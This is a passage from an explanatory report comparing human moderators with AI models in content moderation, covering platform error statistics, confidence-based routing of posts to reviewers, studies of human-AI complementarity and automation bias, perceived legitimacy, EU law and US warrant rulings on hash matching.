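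TikTok's 93.8% recall appears to cover only violations that the company eventually found. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, from Mobile Marketing Reads, gives the same figure for the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without prior human review. If these are the same statistic, a coded threat that neither software nor moderators noticed would not count as missed.

Meta's earlier reports used a simpler measure, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. This was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook content in individual languages, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rate in every language was above the overall figure, apparently because that figure also covered other kinds of action. Meta warns that some restored content was not removed by mistake, and that it does not restore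 everything it removes wrongly. Maltese speakers may therefore have had more content wrongly removed than Slovenian speakers, or they may have appealed more often.

The common template also requires error rates for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Meta supplied them for Facebook and Instagram. LinkedIn covered 22 languages and X only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

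Trujillo and colleagues found problems in all eight platforms' reporting, including large differences between the reports and the public database. YouTube, for example, reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database contained only 170,000. The researchers advise against using this data to compare platforms without further checks. Software bugs also affected YouTube's figures for reinstated videos in the third quarter of 2023, according to Google's log of corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

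### Data that would settle the comparison

A fair comparison of moderators and models would start with a random sample of posts rather than with appeals. A platform could assign some incoming posts at random to a person or a model, or have both judge each post without seeing the other's decision. Comparing decisions on the posts each already reviews would not be enough, because platforms tend to send harder cases to people.

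Several specialists would then review the posts again, with the conversation, the account's history and any other context that emerged later. They should not know who made the first decision or what it was. Each should decide independently, so that the platform can separate clear mistakes from cases on which the specialists disagree. The sample would have to include posts that stayed up, because a sample of removed posts contains no missed violations. Violations are rare, so the platform should include extra reported posts and posts with middling scores, then weight the results to match the real mix of posts on the platform.

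A large company could afford this. It would need about 1,800 posts judged by people and another 1,800 judged by the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 13%. Separate results for each policy and language would require more posts, but still a tiny share of what platforms review.

Platforms already do parts of this work. Google has people check random samples from Maps, and YouTube sends a sample of viewed videos to reviewers to estimate how often people watch content that breaks its rules. Meta says in its Facebook report that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its algorithms and its reviewers, but it combined algorithm and reviewer decisions when it published the share of its removals that were correct.

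## Whether a person added to a model improves the decision

Sending some posts to reviewers produces fewer mistakes than using a model alone only if the last two premises of the argument for human review hold. The system has to send reviewers the posts they judge better than the model does, and reviewers have to judge those posts independently.

### When adding people reduces mistakes

Suppose a platform sends a share *q* of its posts to people. The model still decides all the others, so the overall error rate can change only through the routed posts:

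error rate of the combination = model's overall error rate − *q* × (model's error rate on routed posts − people's error rate on routed posts)

People help if they make fewer mistakes than the model on the posts they receive, even if they would make more on all the others. Complementarity is a stricter test because people and the model together must beat both people alone and the model alone.

In this invented example, a model decides 10,000 posts and can pass the 1,000 it is least sure about to either of two teams.

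| | Mistakes on 1,000 routed posts | Mistakes on other 9,000 posts | All mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Team A alone | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Team B alone | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| Model plus team A | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Model plus team B | 320 | 300 | 620 |

A manager who compared only overall accuracy would hire the wrong team. Adding Team A to the model removes 100 mistakes, even though the team is much less accurate than the model overall, perhaps because its members get bored and slip on easy posts. Team B is more accurate than the model overall, but adding it creates 20 mistakes because its advantage is on the 9,000 posts it never sees. Those might include friendly uses of a reclaimed slur that the model removes with great confidence.

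### Routing by confidence

Platforms usually route to human reviewers the posts on which the model is least confident. For this to work, the model's mistakes need to have lower confidence scores than its correct decisions. This property is easily confused with calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy, so that the model is right about 80% of the posts on which it is 80% confident. A model that was 85% confident about every post, and right about 85% of them, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for routing. Scores of 99.9% when the model was right and 99% when it was wrong would be ideal for routing, even though the model would be badly overconfident.

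Hu measured both properties in *Safety-Flag*, using about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores by a single number reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but could not change the order of the scores, so the same items would have gone to review. The models' 1-to-10 ratings of their own confidence were better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, but the probabilities were better at identifying mistakes.

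A researcher can test how well a model's confidence predicts its mistakes by sending more and more of the least confident items to people and plotting the error rate on those that remain automated. The curve falls steeply if the mistakes are concentrated among the least confident items, and stays flat if choosing items by confidence is no better than choosing them at random. For three of Hu's models, the table gives the point on this curve where half of the items go to review. The last column follows from the other two.

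| Model | Error on all items | Error on most confident half | Error on least confident half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 8% | 26% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32% | 25% | 40% |

Hu tested no human reviewers, but the last column shows the error rate they would have to beat. Reviewers who misjudged a quarter of those items would improve OLMo's results a lot and Gemma's slightly, but would make Qwen's slightly worse. A real platform could send only a small fraction of its posts to people, and the model's error rate on that fraction would probably be higher and therefore easier to beat.

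Even with half of the items under review, about a quarter of Gemma's mistakes and almost two-fifths of OLMo's were in the half that no person would have checked. Such confident mistakes limit what even good reviewers can achieve, because reviewers would never see them. These mistakes may also include many of the cases where local knowledge matters most, such as a reclaimed slur scored 0.98 or a coded threat scored 0.05.

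Which model should do the first pass depends on how rare harmful posts are and how much a missed violation costs. If π is the share of posts that are harmful and a missed violation costs λ times as much as a false alarm, Hu's formula for the average cost per post is:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

The table applies it to the models' published error rates and adds a program that flags nothing. Penalties are per 100 posts, with a false alarm counting as 1.

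| Harmful posts | Cost of a miss | Qwen2.5 32B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 7B | Flag nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 17 | 32 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 53 | 51 | 275 | 500 |
| 5% | 1 | 18 | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| 5% | 10 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 50 |

OLMo misses many violations but raises few false alarms, so it is the best of the three when harm is rare and both mistakes are equally bad. In that situation, though, a platform would do even better by flagging nothing. These models are small and old, and many of Hu's harmless items were chosen to look harmful, so a good model's false-alarm rate on ordinary posts would be far lower.

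### A router trained to find mistakes

A platform can also train a separate model to predict when the moderating model is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this using signals such as the probabilities of the moderating model's possible answers and its stated confidence. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, the firm behind the 1,500-video comparison.

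On short texts moderated by GPT-4o mini, their router sent 148 of about 900 decisions to review. Judging by its published scores, it caught about 105 of the model's 150 mistakes. The best standard confidence measure needed 331 reviews to catch about 117, so the router was clearly better at choosing which decisions to send.

The paper reports that this cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38, but that figure is far too high because the formula counts the saving from each caught mistake twice. It leaves the mistake out of the total, then also subtracts the mistake's cost from the cost of the review. The researchers assume that a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake. If each item counts only once, the router's 148 reviews and 45 remaining mistakes cost as much as 140 mistakes, compared with 150 if it had never asked a person.

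Even that small saving assumes that reviewers are always right. If they got a fifth of the routed items wrong, the total cost would rise to the equivalent of about 169 mistakes, compared with 150 for the model alone, and the platform would do better to trust the model. But if one mistake cost as much as ten reviews, using the router and the same reviewers would be better, with a total cost equivalent to about 89 mistakes.

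### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations improved on the better of the two when that was people, and did worse when it was the AI.

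The same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. Across 420 papers, nearly all of them new, people with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

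The second comparison rests on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. This omission matters for moderation because a vendor can truthfully report that its tool makes moderators more accurate even if the tool would be more accurate without them. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, since whichever did better alone in a given experiment, the people or the AI, probably had some luck. The experiments covered very different tasks, so the average is a poor guide to any one moderation queue. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, which is closer to what routing does, though the researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

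A Google DeepMind study shows that routing can work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several online workers.

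Although people were less accurate overall, they did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, getting 71.3% right while the AI got 60.5%. Those sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

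Two follow-ups in 2026 tested harder and more varied tasks and had much less success. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online workers with GPT-5 mini on questions about science, long documents and deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more right answers out of 952, which could easily be chance. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people only 28.4%, so routing all of these to people would have added mistakes. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors.

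Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and biased answers. People and Claude Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a router that always picked whichever of the two was right would have reached 78%. The routers the researchers built averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even when the researchers picked the best routing rule for each set-up after seeing the test results.

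So people often knew something the model did not, but nothing reliably indicated when. Routing items by their content instead of the model's confidence caught more of the people's useful corrections, but it also overrode more of the model's correct judgments. The follow-ups are limited as evidence about moderation because neither used professional moderators or ordinary social media posts. Shi and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks on which models did poorly, which left people more room to help than they would have in an easier queue.

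### When reviewers see the model's answer

Automation bias pulls reviewers' decisions towards the model's, so the two error rates in the formula move closer together and routing gains less.

Shi and colleagues gave some reviewers three possible answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each. They shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage reviewers from deferring to its first choice. Reviewers' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without the answers and 61.7% with them. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the items Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 points, which adds little for a platform that already has Sonnet's answer.

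Help from Gemini had a similar effect, and raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5%. A platform that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would have counted this as a success, even though the reviewers were correcting fewer of the model's errors. The researchers caution that they did not design these comparisons to prove cause and effect. But Xu and colleagues found the same imbalance. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

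One remedy is to show reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on sentences their AI was unsure about. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. With only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, people improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. Sending the uncertain sentences to these reviewers brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

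Practice may account for part of that gain, since some reviewers had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, the system reached 90.3% with experienced reviewers who had no help. Showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Professional moderators have far more practice than these online workers, so a tool that helps beginners might not help them, or might make them less accurate.

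An experiment on chatbot conversations also found that people judged more accurately with evidence from a model than with a model's verdict. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 online workers to judge conversations from the Google chatbot dataset described earlier. All of them saw how one demographic group of raters had labelled each conversation, and had to predict whether the majority of all raters had labelled it toxic. They were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 48.2% with a model's prediction. When another model pointed out features of the conversation that the group's label had not taken into account, they were right 60.9% of the time.

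That is a large improvement, but the starting point was no better than chance. The researchers had also trained the model to find cues that predict the majority's vote. People may therefore have learned from it what most raters think, rather than how to apply a platform's rule.

Experiments with working moderators are rare. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found that structured explanations cut moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them. The time saved is not clearly a benefit, because an explanation may speed up a decision either by pointing to the relevant words or by making checking seem unnecessary.

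Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing it on confidently wrong answers. Moderators would still know the post had been flagged, but a platform could weaken that hint by mixing in posts the model had cleared. It could also measure the bias by hiding the model's suggestion on a random share of posts and comparing how often reviewers disagree with the model with and without it.

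### Other uses of the same hours

Having people decide individual cases takes a lot of their time. In the DeepMind experiment, each of the 280 routed sentences received about 5.5 human ratings, which led to about 30 fewer mistakes. At the average pace of 25 ratings an hour, preventing each mistake took about two hours of human work, or more if hard sentences took longer to rate.

People can instead decide in advance when to trust the model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for a toxicity classifier. The system flagged a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the classifier labelled it toxic. "You" was a useful keyword for Wikipedia comments because the classifier was good at distinguishing attacks from innocent uses of the word, though the keyword would be useless as an ordinary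 filter.

The rules made the classifier's flags more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit comments. The combination also beat keyword rules without a classifier on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the classifier's training data, but not on Reddit comments. The researchers had previously tried a version of the classifier on a real Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised so many false alarms. The experiment with rules focused on precision and ignored comments outside the rules, so it doesn't show how much abuse such a system would miss. Still, one good rule can affect thousands of comments, unlike a decision on a routed post, which affects only that post.

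Auditing a random sample of the model's decisions has a similar advantage. Suppose a model decides a million posts a week and reviewers have time for 1,000 more. If they review routed posts, on which the model is wrong 35% of the time and they are wrong 20% of the time, they prevent a net 150 mistakes a week. If they instead audit 1,000 random decisions and the model's error rate is 2%, the sample will contain only about 20 mistakes.

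But suppose the model also confidently misreads a slang phrase in 2,000 posts a week. Routing by confidence would never send those posts to a person. A random sample would contain two of them on average, and at least one in about 86% of weeks. Reviewers might need several weeks to notice the pattern. If they then changed the model's instructions to fix even half of these mistakes, they would prevent 1,000 a week without reviewing those posts. Deciding routed cases brings a smaller but more certain benefit, so a sensible platform would probably have reviewers both decide routed cases and audit random samples. It needs some audits because without them it cannot know the error rates in the routing formula.

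Changing the instructions may not work, because some models keep applying their own general standard of harm whichever criterion they are given. It is therefore worth spending some hours on test sets, which are collections of posts that specialists have already agreed how to classify. Staff can use a test set to check whether a new instruction corrects the model's handling of the slang phrase and whether it causes other errors. They can run the same test whenever a supplier updates its model.

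Some routed cases are also better treated as questions about the rule. Bachar and colleagues let their models answer that the evidence or the definition was inconclusive. They propose sending posts with missing evidence to senior reviewers and revising the policy when a definition is unclear. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that people have to stay involved because AI "can only look backward", while applying a community's values involves deliberation and appeals. That is a strong argument for having people settle new kinds of case and revise the rules, but a weaker one for having them decide the next thousand posts of the same kind, because a model can apply the revised rule.

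### A second model instead of a person

The routing formula applies to any second reviewer, including another model. A second model's value depends on how often it is wrong about the posts that are difficult for the first.

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and those of a three-person majority vote. A perfect router choosing between the two models would have been right on 74.9% of the test items, and one choosing between the human vote and either model would have been right on about 78–79%. People therefore had more to add, but a second model offered a good part of the same potential improvement. Hu's check of his labels also suggested that two leading models from different companies may share mistakes.

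A second model costs less than human review. Suppose that on 1,000 routed posts the first model would make 300 mistakes, a second model 230 and people 200. At the review costs that Levi and colleagues reported, using people instead of the second model would prevent 30 more mistakes for about $630 extra, or $21 each. The second model might make as few mistakes as people if it could also see the conversation and the account's history, which the first model did not have.

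If a platform used both models and sent reviewers only the posts on which the models disagreed, no reviewer would see the posts that both misclassified in the same way. The platform would therefore have to set aside some reviewer time for random checks.

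## Reasons for human review that do not rest on accuracy

Even if a second model could correct as many mistakes as a human reviewer for a fraction of the price, many people would still want a person to decide the hard cases. Some think users deserve a hearing, and others think that someone must answer for the decision or that the law requires a person. None of these reasons depends on people making fewer mistakes than models, but each relies on assumptions that may not hold for an ordinary moderator working through a queue.

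### Reasons and a hearing

Huang rejects accuracy as the aim for hard cases and starts from the power that platforms hold. No constitution or election authorizes a platform to limit what people can say, so it has to justify that power to its users. People who lose a hard case may never accept the decision as correct, but they may accept it as legitimate if they get good reasons and a hearing.

This supports human review only if people give better reasons and a better hearing than models do. Huang does not think ordinary moderators do. The table shows how he rates four kinds of reviewer on hard cases.

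| | Quality of reasons | User participation |
|---|---|---|
| Older machine learning | Low | Low |
| Language models | Medium | High |
| Ordinary moderators | Medium | High |
| Experts | Superior | Medium |

These ratings are Huang's judgments, not measurements. If they are right, his argument supports giving hard cases to experts, with language models helping to explain decisions and talk to users, but it offers little support for using contractors.

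Even the medium rating for models' reasons may be too high. Huang cites research suggesting that models can explain decisions well on posts they might misread themselves, once a person has told them the outcome, and he sees this as a way to save experts' time. But a model that can do this could presumably justify the opposite outcome too. The user who posted the recruitment image might receive a fluent explanation of why the caption counts as praise, written by a model that would have defended it as satire just as fluently. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a platform that uses models to do this can do it for millions of users.

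In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog), the legal scholars Griffin and Stallman (2024) argue that content on a large platform is too varied, and rules change too often, for reviewers to build up a consistent body of reasoned decisions like a court's. This is a good objection to treating moderation decisions as precedents. It has less force against giving reasons to the user concerned, who can learn from an explanation even if nobody else reads it.

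### Whom people trust to decide

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's acceptance of a moderation decision depends on who made it. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts, nearly all chosen because an earlier group had disagreed about them. Each post came with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up, attributed at random to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions about the process, such as whether they trusted it and whether Facebook should keep using it, for a total score between 5 and 25.

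Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Contractors scored 0.8 points higher than algorithms, but that could easily be due to chance. The true difference could plausibly favour contractors by as much as 2 points or favour algorithms by as much as 0.4. Experts scored 1.0 point higher than contractors, which could also be due to chance.

At the end, participants compared the four processes directly.

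| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithms | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panels | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| User juries | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Contractors did badly here, largely because participants expected a single person to follow their own beliefs or the company's agenda. In their written answers, 42% of participants favoured groups over individuals in some way. These participants wanted expertise and more than one opinion, which a lone moderator does not offer.

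Whether people agreed with the outcome mattered more than who decided it. Each step towards agreement on a five-point scale added about 1.9 points to the score, slightly more than the gap between algorithms and expert panels, and the two ends of the scale differed by about 7.4 points. One of the five questions asked how satisfied people were with the decision, so some of this effect is built into the score, but Pan and colleagues found consistent results when they analysed the questions separately.

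No process can satisfy everyone with a decision on a post that divides users evenly, but the choice of process may still help. The study found no sign that expert panels lost their advantage among people who disliked the outcome, and those are the people a platform has to persuade.

Two other experiments found more trust in people than in AI. In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022), participants used a simulated social network for two days and saw a moderated comment that was either clearly harassing or ambiguous. The site attributed the moderation to other users, an AI system or an unspecified source. According to Newswise, the nearly 400 participants questioned the AI more than the alternatives only when the comment was ambiguous. This fits the intuition that people should handle borderline cases, but the human moderators were fellow users, so the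 experiment did not test trust in professionals.

Wiesner (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users for *Tackling (misleading) incivility online* and found that they accepted moderation more readily from people than from AI. According to Barr's University of Vienna summary, participants judged scenarios that also varied in the type of comment, the response to it and whether the moderator gave an explanation. Participants generally wanted moderators to delete insults but preferred misinformation to be answered, for example with counterspeech. Their politics and views on censorship also affected their answers.

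All three experiments measured whether people accept a decision, which is different from whether they should. If acceptance were all that mattered, a platform could falsely label its model's decisions as human, or decide whatever most users wanted. Neither would give a user on the losing side a good reason to accept the result.

### Who answers for the decision

Another argument is that someone must answer for a decision to silence a user. A model cannot, because nobody can sack it or take it to court. On this view, a person should make the decision or at least approve it.

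Accountability does not require a human reviewer, because the company can answer for what its model does. Griffin and Stallman note that the Digital Services Act already sets rules on platforms' liability and has regulators supervise the platforms. Moderators, meanwhile, are often badly placed to answer for decisions. Huang says an ordinary review usually takes 10 to 30 seconds. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, describes outsourced moderators who review hundreds of items a day under complex, often-changing policies that they have to memorise. Large platforms also separate the people who write the rules from those who apply them, so moderators have to apply even rules they think are wrong. Adding a moderator under these conditions mainly gives the company someone to blame.

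Ben Green made a similar argument about government algorithms in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility. His point is stronger for moderators who see the model's suggestion, because automation bias inclines them to accept it.

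A reviewer could answer for a decision if she had time to study it, the power to reverse it and some way to challenge the rule. Few moderation jobs offer this, but platforms could create more that do for the most serious decisions. Griffin and Stallman suggest that almost anyone about to lose all access to a platform should be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them properly, with possible exceptions such as spam accounts. For lesser decisions, they reject the idea that human review protects users' dignity, because they see nothing dignified in having a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post.

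Human staff can also hold a company accountable less formally, by telling outsiders what it is doing, as Meta's employees did when they spoke to the Guardian. To do this, they need access to the decisions but do not have to make each one.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to involve people in deciding complaints, but not in making the first decision. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman argue that staff can supervise the complaint system as a whole without seeing every complaint. They cite Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory introduction, which refers to human review of complaint-handling systems.

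This is harder to reconcile with the article's wording. The article refers to decisions, and if nobody has read a complaint, the decision on it would seem to rest solely on automated means. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Even the stricter reading would not guarantee a careful review, because the Act contains almost nothing on moderators' pay, training or working conditions.

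The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can also apply to first decisions, but only serious ones. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on it must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Removing a comment probably would not affect anyone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, but disabling an account from which someone earns a living might. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by clarifying that it can apply even when a human could have made the decision.

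### When US police need a warrant

In parts of the United States, police may need a warrant to open a file reported as child sexual abuse material if nobody at the company has looked at it. A Google employee or contractor views such an image or video once, and software then turns it into a hash, a string of characters that identifies it. When a user uploads a file with a matching hash, Google has to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the report to police. Google sent 547,875 such reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), and it sends some reports without anyone viewing the user's copy.

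The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private parties. If a private party has already searched something, police may repeat the search without a warrant as long as they learn nothing new. In the leading case, from 1984, FedEx employees had opened a package before they called the authorities. Courts disagree about whether a hash match is like opening the package.

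The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2021 that a software match alone does not allow police to open a file without a warrant. In *United States v. Luke Wilson*, Google's software had matched four email attachments, and an officer had opened them without a warrant. The "critical fact", according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment*, was that no Google employee had viewed the images before the officer did. The Second Circuit reached the same result in 2024. The Fourth Circuit followed in March 2026, comparing a private Google Drive account to a filing cabinet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026).

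The Fifth and Sixth Circuits take the opposite view, and the Eleventh joined them in July 2026 in *United States v. Brillhart*. It reasoned that the computer had only saved one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) reports that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had also ruled for the police in January, in a case about a video that nobody at Snapchat had viewed.

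The courts that require a warrant did so mainly because the user's own file was still private and unopened, not because they thought the matches unreliable. A company employee who views the file therefore adds legal value even if she never corrects the software. Her contribution is modest, however, because police can ask a judge for a warrant instead, and the Second Circuit said that a hash match may well justify one by itself. Skipping the employee's review also does not always ruin a case. In *Johnson*, the D.C. Circuit left open whether the detective had needed a warrant but upheld the conviction, partly because a magistrate judge had told him he did not need one.

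Copies of known abuse material are rarely borderline. The rulings may matter more for a model that flags new images, because the reasoning in *Brillhart* depended on an earlier human review, and nobody has seen those images in any form. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had accepted even an inexact match with a known file as a private search.

The Supreme Court may make the employee's role irrelevant or more important. In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that Adam Blocker had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by agreeing to the provider's terms of service. If that view prevailed, it would not matter who had opened the file first. Blocker has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling in *Blocker v. United States, Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). He relies on *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the Court held in June that police carried out a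 search when they obtained a phone user's location data from Google.

### Disputes as a source of rules

Disagreement among moderators can show a platform where its rules are unclear. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2024, Meta's automated systems had flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times for possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then reached opposite decisions. Specialists concluded that the video broke no rule, and the Board agreed. Meta could have learned from the reviewers' disagreement, but not from the flags, that the rule was hard to apply to this speech.

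Disputes over a rule can improve it only if someone notices them and tells whoever writes it. If one moderator decides each post, there is no disagreement to record unless a user appeals. If the people who write the rule work in another department or company, they may never hear that moderators interpret it differently.

A few experts reviewing a sample could probably find most unclear rules. Griffin and Stallman recommend that policy specialists examine representative samples of decisions instead of having people hurriedly review every case. Suppose a platform gets 10,000 hard cases a week, and 200 of them depend on the same unclear phrase in a rule. If several specialists independently review the same random 300 cases, they will see about six of the 200 on average, and at least three in about 94% of weeks. They could then compare their answers and find the problem. If 100 moderators instead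 split all 10,000 cases, each would see about two of the 200, but nobody would see a disagreement because only one moderator would judge each case.

Sampling works less well for rare problems. If five cases a week involve a new coded threat, a sample of 300 will include one of them about one week in seven. The specialists would often learn of the threat sooner from users, or from moderators who know the community, so a platform that dismissed all its moderators would lose some of these warnings.

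Finding that a rule is unclear also does not settle what the rule should be. Pan and colleagues suggest that an independent expert panel draft the guidelines and perhaps hear the most controversial appeals. Expert panels were the most trusted reviewers in their study, and in this role each of their decisions would affect many posts.

### The harm to moderators

The benefits of human review have to be weighed against its effects on reviewers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls the mental health consequences of moderation "devastating" and considers the main benefit of automation to be that it spares moderators from them. An older EFF article reports that some outsourced workers earned as little as $6 a day.

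Automation reduces this harm but doesn't end it, because the people who label training data see much the same content. Hash matching reduces it further, because once someone has viewed a file, software can identify every later copy. The warrant rulings limit this benefit in some states, where an employee must view each user's copy if the company wants police to be able to open the file immediately.

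Protecting moderators from disturbing material conflicts only partly with having people review borderline cases. Much of the worst material is easy to classify, while many hard cases depend on a joke, a quotation or a reclaimed slur. A platform could automate most decisions about known abuse images and still have people review the slurs. The two goals do conflict when a case is both disturbing and hard to judge, as with some photographs of massacres. For these cases, it makes sense to limit how many people see the image and to choose reviewers who can interpret it.

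Griffin and Stallman say that preserving jobs is a very bad reason for human review, given moderators' working conditions. They would prefer a smaller workforce with better pay and training. The Barcelona moderators whose union went to court over their redundancies may disagree. But if a platform owes those workers something, it could provide redundancy pay or other work without exposing them to more harmful material.

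### What the Oversight Board and EFF propose

The Oversight Board is preparing industry-wide guidance on using language models in moderation, which it announced in October in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It sees possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less psychological harm to reviewers. Its concerns include bias, invented facts, poor understanding of sarcasm and coded language, and whether platforms can trust the models during a crisis. The Board has asked the public how platforms should route cases and when they should pass them to human reviewers, and has not assumed that people should decide every hard case. Its research draws on confidential early access to Meta's new system, so outsiders will be able to check its conclusions only as far as Meta lets it publish the evidence.

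York and McSherry, writing for EFF in July, want people to keep a larger role. The first of their eight recommendations is that automation should help moderators, not replace them. They also want human moderators to decide all appeals promptly, after users have had a chance to provide context. They call for regular audits for bias and ask lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively mandate automated moderation. Part of their case does rest on accuracy. According to leaked Meta documents they cite, the company's terrorism-detection software incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, though that figure predates today's language models.

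Griffin and Stallman consider human review of every contested decision impractical. The numbers suggest that this depends on what a review involves. EU users made about 45 million complaints to platforms in the second half of 2025. If a full-time reviewer works 900 hours in six months, the platforms together would have needed:

| Time per complaint | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---:|
| 1 minute | About 840 |
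| 10 minutes | About 8,400 |
| 1 hour | About 50,000 |

Griffin and Stallman counted 15,000 moderators worldwide at Facebook alone, so large platforms could have a person look briefly at every EU complaint. But a brief look offers little of the explanation and responsibility that make human review worth having. An hour with someone who reads the account's history and talks to the user would offer much more, and platforms could reserve it for people who might lose their accounts.

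## Human review inside AI companies' safety systems

Companies that run chatbots have people judge borderline content when labeling examples to train safety classifiers, checking the automated graders that score models in safety tests, and reading flagged conversations before the company bans a user or calls the police. The last task most resembles platform moderation, but the conversations are private and the stakes are higher. A wrong decision can leave a planned attack unreported or send police to the home of someone who was writing fiction.

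### From a flag to a police report

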